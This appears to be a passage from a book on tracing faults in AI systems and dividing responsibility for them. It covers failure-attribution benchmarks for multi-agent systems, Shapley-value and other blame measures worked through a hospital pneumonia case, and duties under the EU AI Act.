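An investigator who corrected only the procedure would see no change and conclude that the search tool was not at fault, and one who corrected only the model would rule out the model in the same way. The faults show up only when someone corrects both, so investigators need to test suspected faults in combination as well as one at a time. Each additional suspected fault doubles the number of combinations, from eight for three faults to 1,024 for ten, so in practice investigators have to choose the most likely combinations.

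### Experiments that repaired one component at a time

Before language-model agents existed, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Microsoft studied this problem in a system that wrote captions for photographs (*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, 2016). A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture. A language model, which had no access to the picture, turned the words into 500 possible captions, and a reranker chose the best one.

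Building a better version of each part would have taken months, so the researchers simulated the repairs. They paid online workers to correct one part's output, then ran the remaining parts on the corrected version. Workers then judged the final captions for 1,000 photographs.

| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
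| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers expected repairs to the detector to help more than repairs to the reranker, but they were wrong. Some repairs made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. With a corrected list, the system produced a caption about a person, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses. Correcting only the detector's words for activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1 per cent. An investigator who repairs a part and sees no improvement therefore cannot conclude that the part was working correctly.

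The method works only if people can read and correct what passes between the parts. It also measures the gain over many cases, so it is more useful for deciding what a manufacturer should fix than for explaining one bad caption.

Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, used the same captioning system to learn when it fails. Their method, Pandora, sorted photographs into groups by subject, such as kitchens or tennis. For each group it built a decision tree, a short series of questions that predicts whether people will find the caption satisfactory. The questions could be about the picture or a component's state, such as the detector's confidence. Trees based on what people saw in the pictures were right about 76 per cent of the time when each group had its own tree, and 60 per cent when one tree covered all the photographs.

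The detector reported a cat in 20 per cent of the photographs, but only 3.8 per cent contained one, so a reported cat was a useful sign of detector error. Patterns like this suggest where to look for a fault. However, a condition that accompanies failure may not cause it, and simulating a repair is a better test of the cause.

### Finding the agent and the step

Faults are harder to trace in teams of AI agents because the agents pass text back and forth over dozens of steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems. For each failure, the task is to name the agent responsible and the "decisive error", the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success.

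Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The best automated methods identified the agent responsible in 53.5 per cent of cases, but the step where the error occurred in only 14.2 per cent. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, their accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero.

A mistake often becomes visible later than the step that caused it. In one example from the benchmark, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings and overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, although it was in the table. At step 19, the system reported that the lists shared five films, when the answer was six. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified step 16 as the decisive error by mapping which steps used the results of earlier ones and tracing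 the wrong number back along those links.

Scores have risen considerably since the benchmark appeared. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that a method Ma and colleagues published later in 2025 found the right step in 36.2 per cent of cases on the same family of benchmarks. DeFA has since scored higher.

| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the original paper, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
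| DeFA, October 2026 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, October 2026 | 300 from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Much of the gain comes from DeFA's method, since the same underlying model found the right step only 17.9 per cent of the time when asked to read the whole log. Stronger models help too. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put the question directly to five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43 to 52 per cent of the short logs and 25 to 39 per cent of the long ones.

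The higher scores on Who&When Pro should be treated with caution. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark was built by taking successful runs, inserting one error into each, and keeping the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but real failures often contain several mistakes. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one method on both kinds of failure, and it found the right step for 90.9 per cent of the inserted errors and 27.1 per cent of the natural failures in another benchmark, TraceElephant. Part of the gap arises because the inserted errors came with about six candidate steps each and the natural failures with about 27, and because the method had far fewer natural failures to learn from. Even so, 27 per cent is the more realistic guide to what an investigator can expect after an accident.

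#### What the logs must contain

Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that, for this reason, at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed. An agent that gives a wrong figure may have misread a good source or copied a bad one, and its output looks the same either way.

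TraceElephant includes every agent's inputs and instructions, tool calls and their results, and the configuration of the whole system. With all of this, an automated analysis identified the faulty step in 30 per cent of failures, compared with 17 per cent from outputs alone. Its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose from 54 to 66 per cent. When it could also rerun the system from a suspected step, it identified the faulty step in 33 per cent of failures.

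TraceElephant also uses a different rule for blame than Who&When. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it pass. The decisive error is the invention under the Who&When rule, because it came first, but the missed check under the TraceElephant rule, because the run could still have been saved until then. Better logs would not settle the disagreement, since both descriptions of the events are accurate, so an investigator has to state which rule they are using before naming the decisive error.

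#### Reading a log or rerunning it

Most of these methods diagnose a failure from a finished log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such a diagnosis cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it, and that a claim about one failure needs either a rerun or a method already checked against reruns. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) changes one step, reruns everything after it several times and measures how often the outcome changes. If an agent wrongly issues a refund, it usually decided to do so before the step that sends the money, and rerunning from earlier steps can locate that decision. So far Shah has validated the method only on small artificial examples with known causes.

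Reruns can also mislead when an agent has changed its environment. Suppose it deleted a file at step 5. If the investigator corrects step 5 in the log and continues from step 6, the agent's history shows no deletion but the file is gone, a situation that could never have occurred. The investigator has to restore the file as well, or restart from before the deletion.

### Rule out the test before blaming the agent

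*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises investigators to check the evaluator and the environment before they blame an agent. A missing permission, an outdated test file or a test that fails at random can make correct work look wrong. To find the source, investigators can run the same work in a different environment, or different work in the same environment, and see whether the failure recurs with the work or with the environment. If a coding agent's change fails a test that the program already failed before the change, the agent probably did not cause the failure.

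The order of events can also be misleading. A failed first attempt may leave behind damaged files that make a sound second attempt fail. Two agents can each make a valid change to the same program, and the changes may conflict only when someone merges them. The agent that finished last then appears to have caused the error, although the fault lies in the merge rules.

Automated judges can take over some of this sorting. The book cites a 2026 study by Raj and colleagues that divided agent failures into 41 types and compared four automated judges with people. The best judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

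$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90 runs out of 100 and agree on 90 of the runs. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A value of 0.76 is therefore substantial agreement.

However, this agreement is about labels, and a person and an automated judge can agree on the wrong cause if they read the same incomplete log. The book recommends using automated judges to decide which cases and steps to examine first, and having a named person sign any finding with serious consequences. When the evidence fits several causes, that person should record the case as "unresolved" and state which missing observation would have distinguished between them.

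### Legal duty without the records

Another company often holds the missing observation. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published in November 2026 by the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot argue that EU law is getting better at determining which organisation has the legal duty, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to explain the decision.

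Several companies usually produce the decision together. When a lender declines an application because of an AI-assisted credit score, the lender, its software provider, the cloud company and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of the record. According to Jankov and Piernot, business software often logs what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds or any processing of the result. Suppliers also update hosted models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

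The reruns depend on these items. The wind-farm company might have the technician's question and the answer "400", but not the passage that the search tool retrieved. It could not then tell whether the assistant had copied an old procedure, which would be an input fault, or ignored a new one, which would be a fault in the model. The supplier of the search tool may have the passage, but it has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself. It may also have deleted the passage after 30 days to save storage or protect customers' privacy.

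Laws on logging and disclosure can make some of these records available, but only if somebody kept them. A buyer can check beforehand whether its suppliers keep enough records by choosing an ordinary answer from the previous month and asking them to reproduce it with the same model version, instructions and documents. Suppliers that cannot do this are unlikely to manage it after an accident.

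## Dividing responsibility when several faults combine

Even complete records may show that several faults contributed to the same wrong decision, and investigators then have to decide how much each one counted. Researchers have proposed formulas for this, and the case of the patient with asthma and pneumonia can test them if we suppose that four things go wrong at once.

| Letter | Fault | Who |
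|---|---|---|
| T | The training records leave out the intensive care that asthmatics received, so the model treats asthma as protective | The manufacturer |
| I | The oxygen level reaches the software as 98 per cent instead of 88 | The ambulance service |
| U | The nurse skips the second examination that hospital rules require before a discharge | The nurse, as operator |
| R | The doctor takes "low risk" to mean "safe at home" and would not look at a second examination | The doctor, as reader |

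Either T or I is enough to make the software wrongly show "low risk". If the score were right, the hospital would admit the patient. Catching a wrong score takes both members of staff, because the nurse has to examine the patient again and the doctor has to act on the findings. A wrong score therefore leads to her death if either of them errs:

$$\text{death} = (T \text{ or } I) \text{ and } (U \text{ or } R)$$

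### When no single fault was necessary

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This is lawyers' standard test of causation, and investigators also apply it when they rerun a case with one input corrected. None of the four faults in this case meets the test, although together they killed the patient. Without the training-data fault (T), the false oxygen level still produces a wrong score and the patient still dies. Without the user error (U), the doctor still misreads the score. The same reasoning applies to the input fault (I) and the misreading (R).

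Lawyers have long known of cases like this. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss two campers who each leave a fire burning. The fires merge and destroy a lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Under a strict but-for test, neither camper would be responsible, a result few people would accept.

One repair is the NESS test, which counts a factor as a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set". T and U together are enough to cause the death, but U alone is not, so T is a cause. I, U and R pass in the same way. Ferey and Dehez point out that an act can contribute without being necessary. The test still gives only a yes or no for each fault.

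### One half each, or one quarter each

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes or no into a number by measuring how close each factor came to being decisive. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. Its degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's degree is 1.

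If the ambulance service had sent the correct oxygen level, the patient's life would have depended on the training data. That is one change, so $k$ is 1 and T's degree is one half. By the same reasoning, I, U and R also get one half. The four degrees add up to two, so they cannot be used as shares of a bill. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out that a lone voter who decides an election 1–0 gets a degree of 1, and so does each of the 100 supporters in a 100–99 win, although the 100 supporters could fairly say that they were not the only ones responsible.

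The Shapley value, which also appears in methods for valuing training records, divides a fixed total. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To apply it here, imagine adding the four faults one at a time in a random order. At some point one of them completes the conditions for the patient's death. A fault's Shapley value is the proportion of all possible orders in which it is the one that does so. In symbols, the value for fault $i$ is

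$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of faults, and the sum runs over every set $S$ of faults that excludes $i$. The number of faults in $S$ is $|S|$, and $v(S)$ is 1 if the faults in $S$ are enough to cause the death and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the probability that exactly the faults in $S$ come before $i$.

T makes the difference only when U, R or both have come before it and I has not. The set of faults before T must therefore be {U}, {R} or {U, R}. Each of these sets has a probability of 2/24, or 1/12, so T's value is 3/12, or one quarter. The other three faults also get one quarter each, for a total of one. In the 100–99 election, each of the 100 supporters would get 1/100.

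In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) give the main argument for dividing blame by the Shapley value. They propose that the shares should add up to the group's total blame, that renaming people should not change their shares, and that someone who contributes more to every possible group should not get a smaller share. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

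The first condition is the easiest to dispute. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how its ingredients combine. Nobody can say what fraction of the taste is due to the carrots, and Cooper thought some group wrongs are equally impossible to divide. Custom may also explain some of the Shapley value's popularity. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) acknowledges other measures and picks this one for "its familiarity and its canonicity".

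### Shares depend on who counts as one party

If the ambulance service had sent the correct oxygen level, only T, U and R would remain, with six possible orders. T completes the conditions in the four orders where it comes second or third. U does so only in the order T, U, R, and R only in the order T, R, U. The Shapley shares are therefore 2/3 for T and 1/6 each for U and R.

The manufacturer's lawyers could object that the nurse and the doctor both work for the hospital. If the hospital counts as one party that either erred or did not, there are only two parties, and the death required errors by both. Each party completes the conditions for the death in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the responsibility. The manufacturer's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the events of that night are the same.

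Regrouping also changes the shares when all four faults are present, most of all if the hospital runs the ambulances too.

| Faults | How the parties are grouped | Manufacturer | Ambulance service | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, U, R | Nurse and doctor separate | 2/3 | – | 1/3 in total |
| T, U, R | Nurse and doctor as one party | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| T, I, U, R | Nurse and doctor separate | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 in total |
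| T, I, U, R | Nurse and doctor as one party | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| T, I, U, R | Hospital also runs the ambulances | 0 | – | 1 |

In the last row, the hospital's own faults, such as I and U, are enough to cause the death. The manufacturer's share is therefore zero, and the manufacturer even fails the NESS test. If the hospital had bought the ambulance service the week before, that alone would have cleared the manufacturer.

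Counting every fault separately avoids that result, but the hospital would then pay less the more mistakes its staff made. Suppose only T and U occur, so the manufacturer and the hospital each get one half. If the doctor then misreads the score as well, the hospital's total falls to one third. A third error by hospital staff that was also enough on its own would reduce it to one quarter.

The formula therefore cannot determine who counts as a party. It is reasonable to count two people as one party when a single organisation could have prevented both errors, for instance by training them and giving them enough time. The case for counting the nurse separately is stronger if she came from an agency that trained her and set her duties. As with system boundaries, the parties should agree on the grouping before anyone is harmed, because afterwards each can work out which grouping would cost it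 the least.

### Comparing the AI-assisted decision with a person alone

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley shares give more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. They begin with a different question: did introducing the AI make wrong decisions more likely? They compare a policy $a$, in which people work with the AI, with a policy $a'$, in which people decide alone. The blameworthiness of introducing the AI is the added probability of a wrong decision:

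$$\delta(a, a') = \max\{0,\; P(\text{wrong} \mid a) - P(\text{wrong} \mid a')\}$$

If doctors wrongly discharge 8 patients in 100 on their own and 11 in 100 with the software, the blameworthiness is 0.03. If the software reduces errors, the blameworthiness is zero. Qi and colleagues then multiply the result by a discount factor of at most 1, to allow for the costs that the AI saves. A factor of 0.6 would reduce 0.03 to 0.018. Neither of their two studies applies a discount factor, and they do not specify how to set it, so a hospital and a bereaved family might well choose different values.

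In some systems, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the others for a human reviewer. One way to assess a single wrong decision in such a system is to ask whether a person working alone would have made the same error. If so, the outcome counts as inevitable, and if not, as avoidable.

| Type of error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Inevitable, and the AI flagged the case | The human reviewer |
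| Inevitable, and the AI did not flag it | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

The middle row may look unfair, since a flag would not have changed the outcome. Qi and colleagues defend it by arguing that a responsible AI system should always consider asking for help, which is an argument about duty rather than causation. Because an AI system cannot explain itself to a family or pay compensation, its share of the responsibility has to pass to the people who built or deployed it.

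#### Essays and X-rays

Their first study used essays by American eighth-graders on whether computers benefit society. Two people had originally graded each essay from 1 to 6, and the final grade was normally the sum of their scores. The researchers replaced one grader with GPT-4 and compared the new totals with the original grades using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The result was 0.478, so they put the system's blameworthiness at 1 − 0.478, or 0.522.

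That figure measures how far the grades moved when GPT-4 replaced a person, not an added probability of error. Subtracting from 1 assumes that two human graders would have been perfect, and in this dataset they nearly are, because their own scores usually make up the reference grade. The study therefore does not show whether the person or GPT-4 judged an essay better, and it does not divide the 0.522 between GPT-4 and the remaining human grader.

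The second study tested pneumonia detection on chest X-rays, with one image model as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, was 0.896 for the stronger model alone and 0.831 for the two together. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The rule therefore makes the reviewer responsible for only the last 2. This is plausible here because the AI rarely flagged cases it was about to get wrong.

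#### A flagged case with a misleading score

The rule works less well when the AI refers a case to a person and also misleads that person. Suppose the software flags the asthma patient for review but displays "probably low risk" beside the flag. Working alone, the doctor would have noticed the patient's laboured breathing and admitted her. After seeing the display, the doctor sends her home.

A doctor alone would have been right, so the error is avoidable, and the rule assigns it to the AI and the designer of the flagging. Qi and colleagues reason that a flag, or a better flagging mechanism, could have prevented the error. But in this case the flag appeared at the right moment, and the error came from the score shown next to it and the doctor's response to that score. Their conclusion comes closer to dealing with this, because it divides avoidable errors by whether the AI requested help and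 allows that the person may be responsible. Their formal definition, however, divides only inevitable errors.

The X-ray study was unlikely to expose the problem because it used an image classifier in place of the doctor. A suggestive label would not sway a classifier as it might a tired person. In the brain-scan experiment on automation bias, the AI's false annotations did sway inexperienced readers. A person read every scan in that experiment, so better flagging could not have helped.

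Another row in the table would close the gap. It would divide responsibility for an avoidable error in a flagged case between the reviewer and whoever designed the display. The reviewer's share would depend on whether she had the information, time, competence and authority to reject the score. The hospital can test the designer's share by showing some doctors the flag alone and others the flag with the score. If the first group does much better, the display is at fault, and the hospital could hide the score until the doctor has recorded her own opinion.

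### How much of the decision came from the person

Counting faults does not reveal how much influence the reviewer normally has. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure this with entropy, the uncertainty in a set of possible outcomes:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x), \qquad \text{responsibility} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

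$X$ is the person's action and $Y$ is the system's output. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the output is known. A doctor's responsibility is 0 if she always follows the score, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if she ignores the score entirely.

Suppose the software rates half of the patients "low risk", and the doctor follows the score nine times in ten, whichever rating it gives. She then sends half of the patients home, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so overriding one score in ten gives her 47 per cent of the responsibility on this scale.

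Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each student saw rectangles and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed whether an automatic system had classified the rectangle as defective. Defective rectangles were easy to tell from good ones for half of the students and hard for the rest. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 87 per cent of the time and one that was right 69 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated how much a perfectly rational inspector would contribute and compared this with what the students did.

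| Student's task | System | Responsibility of an ideal inspector | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | 87% accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | 69% accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | 87% accurate | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap is in the second row, where students who could barely tell the rectangles apart kept overruling a much better system. They would have done better to follow the light every time. A high figure on this scale therefore means that the person influenced the outcome, whether or not that influence was good.

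The right amount of influence also depends on whether the system is set to weigh errors as its user does. Douer and Meyer calculated that an ideal inspector with poor eyesight should have only 12 per cent of the responsibility when the accurate system weighs missed defects and false alarms as she does, but 73 per cent if its designers set it to raise far more alarms than she would want. They tested this prediction in a second experiment with 30 students. Across the two experiments, the predictions correlated strongly with both the measured responsibility and the responsibility students felt.

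#### The dairy operator

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts a wash. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator believes it, the detergent ruins the milk, and the loss averages about 5,000 shekels. Checking a tank that is empty costs 750 shekels because it delays production by 15 minutes.

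The alarm is right 99.975 per cent of the time. Even when the operator suspects that the tank is full, the probability that it is empty is 99.775 per cent. Checking would then cost an average of about 748 shekels in needless delay, while starting the wash would cost about 11 in ruined milk. The best policy is always to obey the alarm, so the operator's measured responsibility is zero. Yet when the researchers described an operator who had obeyed a false alarm and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, the shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held him fully responsible. The researchers questioned only five people and call the answers anecdotal.

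The supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier, argued that the operator could have called him. A phone call takes much less time than a 15-minute inspection, but the calculation left it out, so the figure of zero was based on an incomplete list of options.

The dairy operator's share is zero because obeying the alarm was the best thing to do, but a doctor who is supposed to look at the patient and instead approves every score without doing so also gets zero. Only a comparison with an ideal user distinguishes the two cases. If an ideal doctor's share would be 47 per cent and the actual doctor's is 0, she contributed much less than she should have. The measure also averages over many decisions, so it can describe how a ward works but cannot establish what caused one death.

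### Choosing the baseline

Each of these methods compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened, so someone has to choose the comparison. The Shapley shares for T, U and R compared each party with one that did its job properly. An investigator could instead compare each party's conduct with what usually happens. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of cause that takes normality into account, because people's causal judgements are known to depend on it.

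Suppose nurses at this hospital almost never do the second examination. If the investigator treats the omission as background, a wrong score kills the patient whatever the doctor believes, so the manufacturer's share becomes 1 and the doctor's 0. Suppose instead that the investigator accepts Caruana's observation that every model trained on medical data picks up such patterns, and treats the training-data fault as background. Then the nurse and the doctor each get a share of one half, and the manufacturer gets 0.

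| What the investigator treats as background | Manufacturer | Nurse | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Nurses skip the second examination | 1 | – | 0 |
| Models contain misleading patterns | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Required conduct is a better baseline than usual conduct, because under a baseline of usual conduct the nurses could escape their share of responsibility by all skipping the examination. However, required conduct depends on duty, which is not a causal concept. Duty also determines who can share responsibility. A surgeon passing through the ward could have saved the patient by stopping to look at her, but nobody counts that omission as a fault, because checking on her was not the surgeon's job.

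Mu and Najib (May 2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, combine the NESS idea with the Shapley value in a method that makes the baseline explicit and allows for chance. In their example, two driverless cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first car would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so they would have crashed anyway with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib divide only the avoidable part, 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

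To calculate a car's share, they assume that any car not yet added does its best to prevent the crash. If only the first car fails to brake, the probability of a crash is 0.6. If only the second fails to, it is 0.2. The shares are therefore

$$\tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.24$$

The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes would have been more likely to work. The same reasoning makes sense in a hospital, where a specialist who could easily have caught an error should bear more responsibility than a trainee who would probably have missed it.

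If the comparison were with ordinary cars that brake only half the time, the avoidable part would shrink to 0.52, and the shares would fall to 0.36 and 0.16. Mu and Najib compare against the best possible conduct, which is a strict standard, and a court or regulator might prefer one that people can meet.

All of these methods also need someone to write down in advance how the faults interact. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal accounts of responsibility have mostly dealt with small problems, such as two people throwing rocks at a bottle. Their method, which estimates the effect of leaving out one stage of training, could help divide T among the organisations that trained the model, but it would not help with the nurse or the doctor.

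### Whether a causal share is a share of blame

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected, given what she believed before she acted. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet and the others hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each of them knew there was one chance in ten that his shot would kill, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

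The asthma patient's doctor may have believed that the software was wrong about one patient in fifty and that the nurse always did the second examination. On those beliefs, her own misreading would decide the outcome in one case in fifty, so her degree of blame would be 0.02. If the hospital had warned its staff that the score was wrong for three asthmatics in ten, she ought to have believed that figure, and her degree of blame would be 0.3. Chockler and Halpern let the person applying the formula choose between actual and proper beliefs, and here that choice changes the doctor's blame by a factor of fifteen for the same conduct.

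Blame also depends on how much a person would lose by acting differently. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill. With one set of beliefs about her colleagues, a member who voted no has a degree of blame of 0.073 if she would have lost 2,000 units by switching her vote, and 0.120 if she would have lost 500. They also consider 100 fishermen who each overfish because they expect the others to. No single fisherman could have saved the fish, so each is almost blameless, but the group is plainly to blame if its members could easily have agreed on limits. A nurse on a ward where everybody skips the second examination is in a similar position, and her manager is best placed to arrange an agreement.

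In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) divide a loss in two steps, first by causation and then by responsibility. A weighted version of the Shapley value combines the steps. If the manufacturer and the hospital were both necessary for the death, the ordinary value assigns half the loss to each. If the hospital's conduct was three times as bad, weights of 1 and 3 change the shares to one quarter for the manufacturer and three quarters for the hospital. The weights depend on someone's judgement of how badly each party behaved. If the jury in *Benavides* thought that the crash needed both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design, it must have made such a judgement, because causation alone would have given each party 50%, not 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

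A fixed total suits compensation, because the family's loss has a definite size and any amount one party pays is an amount the others do not have to. It suits accountability less well. The nurse owed the patient a second examination whether or not the doctor also made a mistake, and she should give the family a full explanation even if the other faults reduce her share of responsibility to a sixth. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to one, but they have the same weakness, because the nurse's degree falls from 1 to one half if the doctor also errs.

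Investigators also cannot safely check a calculated share against their own sense of fairness. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI share responsibility for a mistake, people shift it towards the person. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern even when the human user had little agency. Participants rated the user's causal role at 83 on average and the AI's at 57, and rated blame at 86.5 for the user and 57 for the AI. Yet their answers about whether things would have turned out differently did not distinguish between the user and the AI. People who apply the but-for test evenly may therefore still blame the nurse or doctor more than the software, which benefits the manufacturer if nobody asks them why.

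## How law and juries assign responsibility

When a wrong decision injures someone, legislation usually determines part of who is responsible, and a judge or jury decides the rest. The European Union has the most detailed rules for AI. Its AI Act sets duties for organisations that make or use AI systems, and authorities can fine those that neglect these duties. Its new Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people injured by a defective product. The United States mostly applies older state rules on negligence and defective products, and juries often assign each party a percentage of the fault.

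### Duties under the AI Act

The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the pneumonia case, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The nurse and the doctor have no separate duties under the Act, but they do have duties under medical law and their contracts.

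The detailed duties cover only high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices that need outside approval and AI used to search for faces, score credit or decide who receives public benefits. The Act excludes military systems, so it would not cover a European counterpart of Maven. It leaves driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot largely to vehicle law.

| Source of error | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
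|---|---|---|
| Training data | Use relevant, representative data, as free of errors as possible (Article 10) | None, unless the deployer becomes a provider |
| Input data | State what input the system needs (Article 13) and make it resilient to errors (Article 15) | Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and representative (Article 26) |
| Operation | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it (Article 14) | Follow the instructions and appoint competent overseers (Article 26) |
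| Reading of the output | Give deployers the information they need to interpret outputs (Article 13) | Train the overseers (Article 26) |
| Evidence about all four | Build in automatic logs (Article 12) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |

Besides wrong entries, Article 10 requires providers to examine their assumptions about what the data measure. A developer that used health spending to measure health need, or billing codes to identify sepsis, would have to address that choice. Providers must also consider the setting where the system will be used, so the article covers the mismatch between Epic's data and the hospitals that used its model. But the data need to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", so a wrong label does not by itself prove a breach.

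Deployers have a limited duty over input data, which must be "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, which reproduces the law on a European Commission website. A hospital that used a model for adults on small children would probably breach this duty. But a nurse who types 98 instead of 88 has entered relevant data about the right patient, even though the number is false. Article 15 partly addresses this gap by requiring providers to make their systems as resilient as possible to errors that arise when people interact with them. A provider therefore cannot dismiss the nurse's typo as an external fault without also showing that it checked whether its system was vulnerable to such errors.

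Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that helps people interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The deployer must then choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An operator needs information, time, competence and authority before she can fairly take the blame, and the Act mentions all of these except time. A hospital could still comply while giving a well-trained doctor only forty seconds per patient, unless a court decided that "support" includes enough time to look.

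Deployers must also act on warnings. If a hospital has reason to think that a system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A hospital that kept using a sepsis model after several studies showed it missed most cases would have to explain why it had not suspended and reported the model.

Under the Act, police who search recorded images for a suspect's face may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based on the search result alone. Detectives in a case like Robert Williams's could reply that they had also held a line-up, but under Detroit's settlement, a search result and a line-up together are no longer grounds for a warrant.

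### When a deployer becomes a provider

A hospital that deploys an AI system can take on the provider's heavier duties if it alters the system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The third way matters most for general-purpose models. Suppose a welfare office uses a chatbot to decide who qualifies for benefits. The office then replaces the original developer as the provider of what is now a high-risk system. It must meet the provider's duties on data, logs and oversight, although it has never seen the chatbot's training data. Since July 2026 the law has spelled out what the developer must hand over, including technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations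 and failure modes. However, a developer that has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one does not have to hand over any of this. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the welfare office with little of the information it needs to fulfil the provider's duties.

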